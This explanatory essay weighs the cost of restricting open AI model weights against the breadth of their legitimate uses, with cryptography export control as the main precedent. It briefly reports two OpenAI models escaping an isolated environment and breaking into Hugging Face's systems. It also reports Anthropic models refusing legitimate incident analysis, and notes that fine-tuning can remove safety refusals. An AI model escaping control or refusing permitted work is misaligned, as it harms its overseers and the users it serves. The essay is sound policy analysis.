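# How the many uses of AI model weights affect the cost of restricting them

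## Model weights and the ways to restrict them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others post the weights online for anyone to download. Governments have begun to consider limiting these releases because a model that helps an engineer find flaws in a company's network will also help an intruder find them.

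States have long tried to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading, especially weapon designs. Keeping a weapon design secret inconveniences few people because the design has few legitimate uses. The weights of a general-purpose model have many legitimate uses, so restricting them affects translators and cancer researchers as well as people who mean harm. This makes a restriction more burdensome and harder to sustain, but the question of how much was fairly abstract until the American dispute of 2026 over open-weight models.

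### What weights are

A model is a program that carries out a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives a good official account of how developers make one. It is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Developers first design the architecture, which sets the operations the program performs and their order, and write it in code. At this stage the output is close to gibberish. The developers then train the program by feeding large quantities of data through it while an algorithm scores the results and adjusts a set of numbers, which make some operations count for more and others for less. After enough adjustments the program answers well, and the final values of those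 numbers are its weights.

Most of what is worth stealing or restricting in an AI model is in its weights. The architecture and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out, but producing new weights for an advanced model takes a large cluster of specialised chips. Once the weights exist, copying them takes no more skill than copying any other computer file.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file and lets customers send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from fully open-source software, which would include the training data and the code. Many "open" releases leave those out, so a user can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Hugging Face, the main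 public repository for open-weight models, held more than 200,000 text-generating ones in 2025, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Without a threshold, a rule on open-weight models would cover models that run on a phone as well as ones that need a rack of expensive chips.

Having the weights also allows fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of new data to adjust its weights for a particular task. Fine-tuning is a large part of the appeal to businesses. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that companies and researchers like to train a model for their own purposes and keep confidential data on machines they control.

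Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, but the refusals depend on weights that a downloader can change. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal. Users can even weaken safeguards by accident. The same report cites research in which fine-tuning that looked harmless weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often fail to detect the change.

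### Why publication is final

The developer of a closed model can see what customers ask of it, close accounts, repair weaknesses, or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes the model's weights gives up these controls. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy and share them indefinitely, and a copy running on a private machine does not have to send anything back to the developer. The developer therefore cannot monitor how people use the model and has no "kill switch", in Hedlin's phrase, to recall it.

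The developer's only remaining control is the licence, the legal terms attached to the download, and licences have had little effect. Meta forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It asks developers to focus on adding safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

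A rule on open weights has to apply either before publication or to people who use the model afterwards. The second option has some chance of working, because the largest models need hardware that few people own, and many users run them on rented computers, whose owners a government can find. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

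### The vocabulary of export control

Much of the argument over weights uses terms from American export law. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that limit the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department keeps a control list for dual-use items, and each entry has a five-character classification number. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item*, the first character is a digit for the broad category, the second is a letter for the type of product, and the last three identify the entry. In 4E091, which the Bureau created for model weights in 2025, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that fall under the regulations but are not on the list are labeled EAR99, and exporters can usually send them abroad freely unless the buyer, purpose or destination is prohibited.

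A licence is the government's permission to make a particular export. A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions export without applying for a licence. For example, *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, covers software updates and some mass-market software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines "export" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Letting the person read the code or explaining it aloud counts as release, even if no file is handed over. A Californian laboratory that shows controlled source code to a visiting engineer from Brazil has, in law, exported it to Brazil.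 The Bureau's *Deemed exports* explains that permanent residents and naturalised citizens do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

The January 2025 rule applied most of these controls to weights. Entry 4E091 covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, and exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any destination. A licence exception excused companies based in eighteen friendly places, including Australia and the United Kingdom, if they met certain conditions. Two large groups of users kept their access, because the Bureau of Industry and Security put no new limits on foreigners who used a closed model through an app or programming interface and required no licence for open weights.

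The rule never had any practical effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still in the regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026.

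That rule's treatment of open weights fits a wider principle of American export law, which exempts most published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations don't cover software or technology that its owner has made available to the public without limits on redistribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exceptions are some encryption software and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun or its frame, both of which stay controlled after publication. The regulations also treat posting the encryption software on the internet as an export, unless the person who posts it takes precautions such as checking the address of each foreign computer that requests a copy.

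Lawmakers who wanted export licences for open weights would probably need the same kind of carve-out, and it is hard to see how the weights would then stay open, because a developer cannot offer a file to the whole world and also vet everyone who takes it. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that developers would have to identify their customers, which would destroy the core of open access, and that misuse inside the United States would continue much as before.

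### Five kinds of restriction

An export licence is one of several ways to restrict model weights. The five below are ordered from mildest to most severe, based on how many legitimate users each would affect. The order is rough, because how a rule is drafted can matter more than its type.

A procurement ban is the lightest restriction. A government tells its own agencies, and perhaps its contractors, not to buy or use certain models. Private firms, individuals and foreigners can carry on as before. The ban can still be burdensome in countries where the state runs the hospitals and universities. Governments can also use procurement to encourage the use of certain models. Hedlin proposes that American agencies prefer secure, high-performing American open-weight models to closed ones where the agencies gain most from running a model themselves.

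A government can also ban companies from hosting or using particular models. Such a ban applies to cloud providers that run a model for others and to firms that build it into products. It doesn't apply to someone who has the file on a home computer, unless it extends to private use, and it has no effect outside the country. Proposals for these bans usually select models by country of origin. In 2026 that country has been China, which Hedlin says produces most of the capable open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, objects to selecting models by origin and would subject Chinese models to the same mandatory safety testing as any others.

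Export licences restrict sending weights abroad or releasing them to foreign persons, but not domestic use by citizens and permanent residents. They suit closed weights better than open ones, because a developer that keeps its weights knows where they are. They can also restrict access to hosted models, not just the transfer of weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could access two of its hosted models, and the order cut off American customers as well.

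A rule that makes release conditional on testing requires the developer to show that a model is acceptably safe before publishing its weights. If the model passes, every use of it remains possible, including harmful ones that the tests missed. If it fails, the developer may still be able to sell access to it as a closed model. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered version, in which the degree of openness depends on the risk that evaluators find. Such a rule is hard to apply without a common standard for what a model must pass, and their own survey of the field found none in 2025. With minimal evaluation, one company could publish a model that another would have thought too dangerous to open. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on who sets the test, since a test that no capable model could pass would amount to a prohibition.

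The most restrictive option is a ban on publishing weights. To be effective, it must bind the developer and anyone else who might post a copy. Customers could still use closed models through someone else's server, but private fine-tuning and isolated work on confidential data would mostly be limited to copies already in circulation. It is unclear whether such a ban is feasible or lawful. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) asks whether a state could implement one at all. In American law, it is also unsettled whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for that question to be settled. Hedlin, who thinks a ban on open-weight models would be a big mistake, reports that some AI safety experts expect one before long.

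### One model, four users

Suppose that four parties download the same open-weight model. A public hospital runs it on its own servers to summarise patient records without sending them to an outside company. A startup uses rented cloud computers to fine-tune it to read builders' invoices. A university research group examines the weights to find out how the model stores information. A criminal fine-tunes the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then uses it to write fraudulent emails and probe company networks.

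All four have an identical file. They differ in what they do with it after the download, on machines that the developer cannot see, so a rule on the weights cannot depend on how each of them uses the model. A procurement ban would stop the hospital from using it. Under a hosting ban, the startup would lose its cloud provider, while the criminal, working from a machine at home, might not notice. If the weights were under export control as technology, the university might need a licence for a doctoral student from abroad. With a safety test before release, either all four would have received the model or none of them would.

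If a ban on publishing weights passed the following year, each of them would keep the copy they already have but could not get its successor. The startup could probably use a closed model instead, if the price were low enough. The hospital would have to decide whether it may send its records to an outside service. The researchers would be unable to examine the new model's weights, since no closed service provides them. The criminal could try a closed service and risk detection, or keep using the old model.

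## What breadth of use means and what follows from it

Breadth of use is the number and variety of purposes a technology serves. A hospital, a startup, a research group and a criminal can each use the same model weights for a different purpose, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than these four. Breadth counts purposes rather than people, so a million people translating their emails add only one. The count also depends on how finely the purposes are divided, since translation could be one use or a separate use for every pair of languages. Breadth is therefore a rough measure, good enough to establish that a language model is broader than a missile guidance system but probably not to rank two language models.

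### What breadth is not

A technology with many uses can be less valuable than one with a single use. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, quotes two examples from the economic historian Alexander Field. The cotton gin had one purpose, separating cotton fibre from seed, but arguably had a large effect on productivity. The felt-tipped pen has many purposes but is only a slight improvement on earlier pens, so banning it would inconvenience almost everybody but do little economic damage. Nuclear technology is more like the cotton gin. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, classes it as niche because it does little besides deter attacks and generate electricity, though both uses matter a great deal.

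Breadth also differs from the share of uses that are legitimate. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, points out that nails, batteries and mobile phones can all go into a home-made bomb. Nearly everyone buys them for other purposes. DeepNude, an application that used neural networks to remove people's clothing from photographs, had a single, harmful purpose. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give it as an example of a capability that people should prefer not to exist. DeepNude ran on model weights like any other AI system, so claims about the many uses of weights hold only for general-purpose models.

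Separability is the degree to which a rule or a technical measure can block harmful uses while leaving legitimate ones available. Few technologies have more uses than ships, yet the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors and without hampering merchant shipping. Battleships had large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards built them differently from cargo vessels, so foreign intelligence services could tell what a country was building. Vaynman and Volpe call this property distinguishability. It is close to separability, although a government that can recognise a harmful use may still be unable to stop it.

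### Dual use and general-purpose technology

Regulators usually approach these questions through the idea of dual use, which can cover beneficial and harmful uses as well as civilian and military ones. In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, noted that the feasibility and implications of controlling a dual-use item depend on the extent of its other applications. This is also the core of the argument about weights.

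Dual use is normally a yes-or-no label, though, so it doesn't capture breadth, which is a matter of degree. Vaynman and Volpe complain that the label makes armoured vehicles and nuclear technology look alike. *The limits of dual use*, an article about neuroscience, calls the term misleading because the line between civilian and military has blurred, and recommends that regulators identify specific harmful uses instead.

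Forge tries to rescue the term "dual use" by tying it to risk. On his definition, an item not originally intended for weapons has dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. Scissors therefore have dual use at airport security but not outside the baggage hall. Forge excludes readily available objects with a wide range of uses because nobody can control their supply, and he admits that drawing the line there is not entirely satisfactory. This exclusion is a more serious problem for a government considering a new restriction, which has to work out what it can control before it can apply the definition.

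Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of Technology*, report Lin's view that information technology should not count as dual use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do, because it is general-purpose and not directly harmful in itself. This argument applies better to a spreadsheet than to a model that can find the flaws in a company's network.

Economists have a stricter concept, the general-purpose technology, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out in a 1995 paper. It covers technologies, such as the steam engine and the computer, that are used in many sectors, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Bekar and colleagues list six characteristics, including a lack of close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tipped pen. They also observe that these technologies start out crude, often with few uses. The electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and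 1990, so a 1950 estimate of the cost of restricting computers would have missed most of that cost.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) classifies foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications, as emerging general-purpose technologies. It cites research which found that applications built on them could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. But a rule restricting open weights removes only one way of getting the technology. Much of modern life has no alternative to electricity, whereas a person who loses an open-weight model can often use a closed one. The cost of the rule therefore depends a good deal on how often a closed model is an adequate substitute.

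### The argument and its premises

The comparison between models and weapons comes from people inside the industry as well as outside it. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a commentary for the Wilson Center, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened the company's models to a nuclear bomb. Frank thinks it a mistake to treat open models as weapons. The argument from breadth gives one reason to agree with him:

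1. A weapon design has few legitimate uses.
2. The weights of a general-purpose model have many.
3. A restriction on the weights falls on all of these uses together.
4. Therefore restricting the weights costs more than restricting a weapon design, and is harder to sustain.

Model weights have many legitimate uses, including some that closed models serve badly. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which needs a model on board because it cannot wait for flight instructions from a distant server. Open weights also let anyone build a harness, the software around a model that fits it to a particular task. A company with a closed model will build only a limited number of harnesses.

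In another of the commentary's examples, closed models were a poor substitute for an open-weight model in a legitimate use. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with closed models from Anthropic, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The staff then used a version of the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, and it helped them work out what had happened.

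The premise that a restriction affects all uses together is nearly true of a ban on publication, but less true of a procurement ban, which applies only to certain buyers. Anderljung and Hazell argue that controls on capabilities tend to be blunt because they apply long before any harm occurs, when little of the relevant context is known. For example, someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network could be a criminal or a member of the network's own security team. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release can't wait to see what somebody does, as the police usually can.

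Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Many uses add up to a large cost only if they are valuable and the substitutes are poor. Felt-tipped pens have many uses, but banning them would do little harm because people could use other pens. The claim that a restriction is "harder to sustain" is also about politics and needs separate evidence. More users may mean more opponents, but a small loss spread over millions of people can provoke less protest than a large loss to a single industry.

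### Five hard cases

Nuclear weapon designs suit the argument best. Half a century after the first bombs, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the basic mechanisms were widely known while much of the detailed design information remained classified. This secrecy hardly affects civilians, since nobody needs a warhead blueprint to run a power station. But its protection is limited, because a determined state could reconstruct much of the information, given time and money, and the main obstacle to a bomb was getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. Restricting enrichment would affect civilians, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore banned states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but left enrichment legal under inspection.

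Printable gun files, which American law still controls after publication, are harder to classify. Such a file is essentially useful only for making a gun, and guns have few peaceful uses, chiefly hunting and sport. But quite possibly most people who download these files are hobbyists who never hurt anyone. "Few legitimate uses" can mean few kinds of legitimate use or few legitimate users, and only the first is clearly true here. Restricting the files does little harm mainly because law-abiding Americans who want a gun can usually buy one in a shop.

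The genome of a dangerous pathogen interests a fairly small group of specialists, who may use it to develop vaccines and tests. Its value may still be enormous, so the argument from breadth would underestimate the cost of keeping it secret. It is also hard to restrict only the harmful work. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* notes that the same basic research techniques can serve human health or the development of biological weapons. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Forge considers research on the structure of a pathogen that could lead either to a cure or to a more virulent strain. He would share such results with networks of respected colleagues but not publish them openly, which preserves part of their value.

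A restriction does not always fall on all uses together. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and also an ingredient in improvised bombs, and Forge reports that Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply for that reason. Sellers can ask who is buying and how much, so farmers can still get the fertiliser with some paperwork. If someone steals a sack, the rest of the supply can still be controlled. But knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known once it is out, and in this respect published weights are much more like knowledge than fertiliser.

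A DNA synthesiser is perhaps the closest of the five to a general-purpose model, since what it makes depends on what the user asks for. In a chapter of the same book, Douglas imagines a scientist in 2030 who discovers how to make medical viruses cheaply on obsolete benchtop synthesisers, which by then are everywhere. Publishing the discovery could bring new treatments to poor countries, but it would also let any malevolent person with a synthesiser produce vaccine-resistant smallpox. The difference between closed and open-weight models is much like that between ordering DNA from a company, which can screen requests, and owning a benchtop machine, which can be used unobserved.

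Frank argues that if the danger is a biological attack, Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly and leave open models alone. Turning a text into a weapon also requires laboratory access, materials and a way past synthesis screening. The proposal has some force where misuse must pass through a physical bottleneck that a government can monitor, but using a model to break into computers involves no comparable bottleneck.

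### When a restriction pays

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Let B be the value of the legitimate uses and H the expected harm from misuse, both in the absence of any restriction. Let c be the share of legitimate value that the restriction destroys, and e the share of expected harm that it prevents. The restriction then prevents harm worth eH and destroys value worth cB, so it pays when

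eH > cB.

Anderljung and Hazell give an equivalent formula. They multiply a "Value Ratio", the harm of the misuses divided by the value of the uses, by a "Targetedness Ratio", the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on use. (This is the second ratio as it appears in their formula; their prose inverts it.) In the symbols above, the product is (H/B) × (e/c), which exceeds 1 exactly when eH exceeds cB.

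Their formula also breaks e and c into parts. The value of c is the proportion of legitimate uses that the restriction affects, multiplied by the average loss to each. A ban on publishing weights might affect every legitimate user of a model and still have a c of only 0.3, if closed models gave those users 70 per cent of the benefit they would have had from the weights.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are not estimates of anything, and the units are arbitrary.

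| Illustrative case | B | c | H | e | Harm prevented (eH) | Value lost (cB) | Does restriction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | Yes |
| General-purpose weights | 100 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | No |
| The same weights, greater harm | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | Yes |

Restricting the weapon design prevents harm worth 100 times the value it destroys. It ends every legitimate use and stops only half the harm, but those uses are worth very little. The weights start with the same expected harm, but restricting them destroys 300 times as much value, so the restriction fails the test. It would fail even if it prevented all of the harm, because it would save 20 and lose 30. Raising H from 20 to 100 makes the restriction worthwhile with the breadth of the model unchanged, and the break-even point is 60.

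Restricting model weights therefore means losing more benefits when the weights have many uses, but this doesn't settle whether to restrict them. Two well-informed people could easily differ by a factor of five about the expected harm from a new model, and in this example that is enough for one to favor restriction and the other to oppose it.

Douglas gives an example in which the benefit and the harm are both measured in lives. A scientist is deciding whether to find out how to make a strain of influenza spread through the air. The research has a 50 per cent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 people, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. B is therefore 2,500 expected lives and H is 5,000. Abandoning the project removes both, so c and e are each 1. Since H is larger than B, the scientist should abandon it.

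Douglas assumes at first that nobody else will make the discovery. If somebody else might, giving up the project prevents less harm and forgoes less benefit, so the decision may stay the same. Restrictions on weights are more complicated because the two reductions can be unequal. If law-abiding companies comply while criminals download a copy from abroad, the share of harm prevented (e) falls much further than the share of benefit forgone (c).

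There are good reasons not to apply the rule mechanically. Douglas discusses the objections that no single scale captures everything of moral importance, such as how fairly benefits and harms are distributed, and that the probabilities are often guesses. He suggests treating expected values as an imperfect indicator of what to do. The rule also leaves out the expense of enforcement and any loss of privacy or freedom, which should count against a restriction. Restrictions can also reduce safety, since Anderljung and Hazell point out that academics who lose access to advanced models are less able to discover what is wrong with them.

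### Many uses, many misuses

The most serious objection to the argument from breadth is that a tool with many legitimate uses is likely to have many harmful ones too. Hickey makes this point about military use. A model for medical diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. The more general the model, the easier it is to move from one field to the other. Unlike a weapon design, which is dangerous in one way, a capable model might assist with fraud, hacking and toxic chemicals.

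Applying the decision rule to this objection shows that if value and harm grow in proportion, breadth increases the amount at stake but has no direct effect on the decision. If greater breadth multiplies both B and H by ten, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold and the answer stays the same. The ratio of e to c, which measures separability, can still be changed. In the table's middle case, the restriction would become worthwhile if a different arrangement cut the loss to legitimate users from 30 per cent to below 10 per cent and still prevented half the harm.

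Value and harm need not grow in proportion. Most new uses of a model are probably innocuous, and a few capabilities may account for nearly all of the expected harm. Regulators could then prevent most of the harm by removing those few, if they could do so without removing useful capabilities too. Anderljung and Hazell describe a case in which the knowledge a model used to avoid toxic molecules also let it find them. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a model for discovering drugs, and reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. Within a few hours, on a laptop from 2015, it produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

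Anderljung and Hazell would put such models behind an interface that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists working on antidotes. This separates the uses fairly well, but it only works if the weights stay closed. Engineers have proposed technical ways to do the same for open weights, but these have had uneven success.

Breadth may itself make uses harder to separate. Hickey argues that civilian and military uses look more alike as models become more general, so breadth can affect the decision indirectly, by lowering e or raising c. The historical record suggests that technologies are hardest to limit when they are both broad and hard to separate. Vaynman and Volpe examined twenty-four technologies with which states have armed themselves. States managed to limit many broad technologies whose military and civilian uses were easy to distinguish, including aircraft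 and warships. They also reached agreements on nuclear technology, which is narrow but has uses that are hard to distinguish. Almost every attempt failed for technologies that were both broad and hard to distinguish, such as drones, cyber weapons and satellites.

Their explanation concerns inspections rather than lost value. When a technology is widespread, inspectors checking one use of it would see too many other secrets, so states refuse to let them in. This explanation does not apply directly to a government regulating its own companies. But it does suggest that separability is not the only factor, since states found a way to control nuclear technology even though its uses are hard to distinguish.

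Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on AI to fail too, and suggest that states might do better to regulate what people do with it than who possesses it. But a state could then respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for fraud but hardly for an epidemic.

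## Cryptography as the closest precedent

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right secret number, called a key, can read it. During the Cold War the United States treated it as a weapon. Since 2000 American companies have been able to sell most of it abroad with little paperwork. Armies still need it as much as ever, but banks, offices and shops came to need it too, so its history comes closest to testing the argument from breadth.

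Much of the dispute was about key length, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so finding a 56-bit key this way takes 65,536 times as long as finding a 40-bit one.

### A munition with few civilian users

After the Second World War the State Department controlled cryptography as a munition, largely on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that these rules were much stricter than those for dual-use goods. An exporter needed a separate licence for each customer, and officials could refuse it even if the customer would buy similar equipment elsewhere. Few people minded, as hardly anyone outside the government used encryption regularly before the 1970s (Foley, 2019, *Regulating Contested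 Reality*).

Banks were among the first important civilian users of cryptography. In the 1970s they and other companies were starting to send valuable data between computers. In 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified information, and companies adopted it too. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, the NSA had certified more than 400 products using DES by 1986. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing such products after 1988 and promote its own classified designs. In 1987 Congress gave responsibility for civilian standards to a different agency, partly because banks and other DES users worried about the cost of replacing their equipment.

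By the 1990s, companies could also export encryption of any strength under the lighter dual-use rules if the product was meant only for banking or money transactions. This concession was fairly easy to make because officials could distinguish banking equipment, such as cash machines, from military equipment, such as radios.

Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, made a much wider set of uses possible. Until then, two people who wanted to communicate secretly first had to share a key, perhaps by courier. In the new method, each person has two linked keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. This let strangers communicate securely, as online shops and their customers would need to almost twenty years later.

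The NSA sought legal power over this research, like the power the Department of Energy claimed over atomic secrets. It ended up with a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could send it their papers before publication. The government could still control encryption products even though the ideas behind them were public.

### Forty bits

By the early 1990s, encryption was part of ordinary office software. The National Research Council gives the example of Lotus Notes, a group-work program that would not have been viable without encryption, even though customers bought it for other reasons. Controls on cryptography now affected the sale of whole software packages, even though most of their functions had nothing to do with secrecy.

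In 1992 the US government and the software industry agreed that mass-market programs could be exported under the lighter rules if they used one of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys. Diffie and Landau doubt that this compromise pleased anybody. An ordinary personal computer could find such a key in about a month, so the encryption was no use to a company protecting its product plans. But even weak encryption would have been a nuisance to the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording.

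The compromise used encryption strength to separate civilian products from military ones, roughly as a gun law might use calibre. Calibre works for guns because hunters do not need artillery, but a bank moving a billion dollars needs a cipher as good as the one that protects a top-secret message. In the terms used for model weights, the separability of civilian and military uses was very low.

Although the limit applied only to exports, Americans got weaker products too. Software companies made about half their sales abroad, and maintaining two versions of a program was expensive. Netscape offered a free version of its web browser online with 40-bit encryption and sold a boxed version in the United States with keys of up to 128 bits. Most Americans used the free one because it was easier to get. The FBI told the National Research Council's committee that export controls may well have slowed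 the spread of encryption in the United States. Diffie and Landau believe that slowing it there became at least as important a purpose of the controls as their effect abroad.

### The study of 1996

Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances. Its chairman had served in Reagan's State Department, and its members included a retired NSA official. According to Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, many opponents of the controls expected the committee to side with the government. Instead it concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The members with clearances added that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing the classified evidence.

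The committee reasoned in part that encryption serves security as well as privacy, so the usual contrast between the two was misleading. Encryption that protects a company's trade secrets also prevents espionage, and encryption that protects the banking system or the power grid contributes to national security. A restriction could therefore cause some of the same kinds of harm it was meant to prevent. The simple rule that compares the harm prevented (eH) with the value lost (cB) should also include the loss of security among legitimate users.

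The committee did not think that the controls had failed. It believed they had slowed the spread of encryption products, though they could not contain the knowledge behind them. Strong ciphers were available free on the internet, but corporate customers wanted software from established companies. Products from foreign firms were often poor. When the committee looked through the manuals of several, it found one that accepted a key of a single character. (It also warned that American products were not necessarily better.)

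The National Research Council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government gradually relax export controls without eliminating them. It said products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and that the limit should rise as computers improved. Approved companies should be able to get stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted information when the law required it. The council's committee admitted that the NSA would probably lose access to some messages, but considered the general gain in security more important. It expected the remaining controls to give the intelligence agencies time to adapt.

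### From 1996 to 2000

Online commerce was the next use to raise the cost of restricting encryption. A web shop needs encryption to take a card number safely, and the National Research Council had pointed out that a criminal could easily write a program to pick such numbers out of unencrypted traffic. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a policy that he said would support electronic commerce. An executive order in November moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods.

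The change was smaller than it looked. Licensing staff moved from one department to the other, and companies could export 56-bit products freely only if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped this condition in September 1998, but Diffie and Landau report that by then customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits.

*The U.S. Encryption Export Policy*, a law review note by Dinh, defended the controls, arguing that no alternative better balanced privacy, economic growth and national security. But the controls were becoming less effective. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a critical history of the policy, cites a June 1999 survey that found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing cryptographic products, in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were comparable in quality to American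 ones, which had not been clear three years earlier.

In September 1999, as a bill to loosen the controls headed to the floor of the House of Representatives, the government gave in. The rules of 14 January 2000 allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Equipment for large communications networks did not count as retail, and companies still needed permission to sell it to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, since national communication systems were the main target of American interception. The new rules finally separated some of the uses officials feared from most of the ones they did not. They did this by type of product and customer, and key length hardly mattered.

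Breadth was clearly one cause of this reversal, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. Diffie and Landau give most prominence to the internet, which created demand for encryption and made software harder to control. They add that programmers abroad could easily put strong encryption into open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The armed forces had also become users with an interest in looser controls, because they wanted to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to be secure. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The reversal lasted even after the attacks of September 2001, when one senator called for controls on encryption but found no support in Congress or the administration and dropped the idea within weeks.

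### What the controls cost

Estimates of the damage varied enormously. The National Research Council collected the first four figures in this table from trade associations whose members sold the affected products. The last is from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank.

| Source of the estimate | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, 1995, citing another group's survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
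| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | American companies' revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible yearly losses by 2000 on cryptographic products | $3–6 billion |
| The same | Possible yearly losses by 2000 on the computer systems sold with them | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Direct and indirect losses over five years | $35–96 billion |

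The Council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. One difficulty was deciding what counted as a lost sale. A foreign customer who never approached an American company might have been avoiding the export rules, or might have thought the product too expensive. Another difficulty was deciding whether to count only the value of the encryption or the price of the whole program that contained it. The committee thought even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, was not trivial and would soon grow.

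The Economic Strategy Institute tried to count losses to users as well as sellers. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, a summary of a newspaper report, gives the example of companies that passed up cheaper computer networks because they worried about security. Erik Olbeter, the study's main author, called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the technology industry. A news digest quoted in Metzger (1998), *U.S. Encryption Policy Could Cost Companies $9 Billion*, estimated that encryption software makers would lose $9 billion in sales over the five years. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the total, so most of the estimated cost fell outside the companies that made the restricted software. We would expect this from the argument from breadth, but the losses outside those companies were also the hardest part of the estimate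 to measure.

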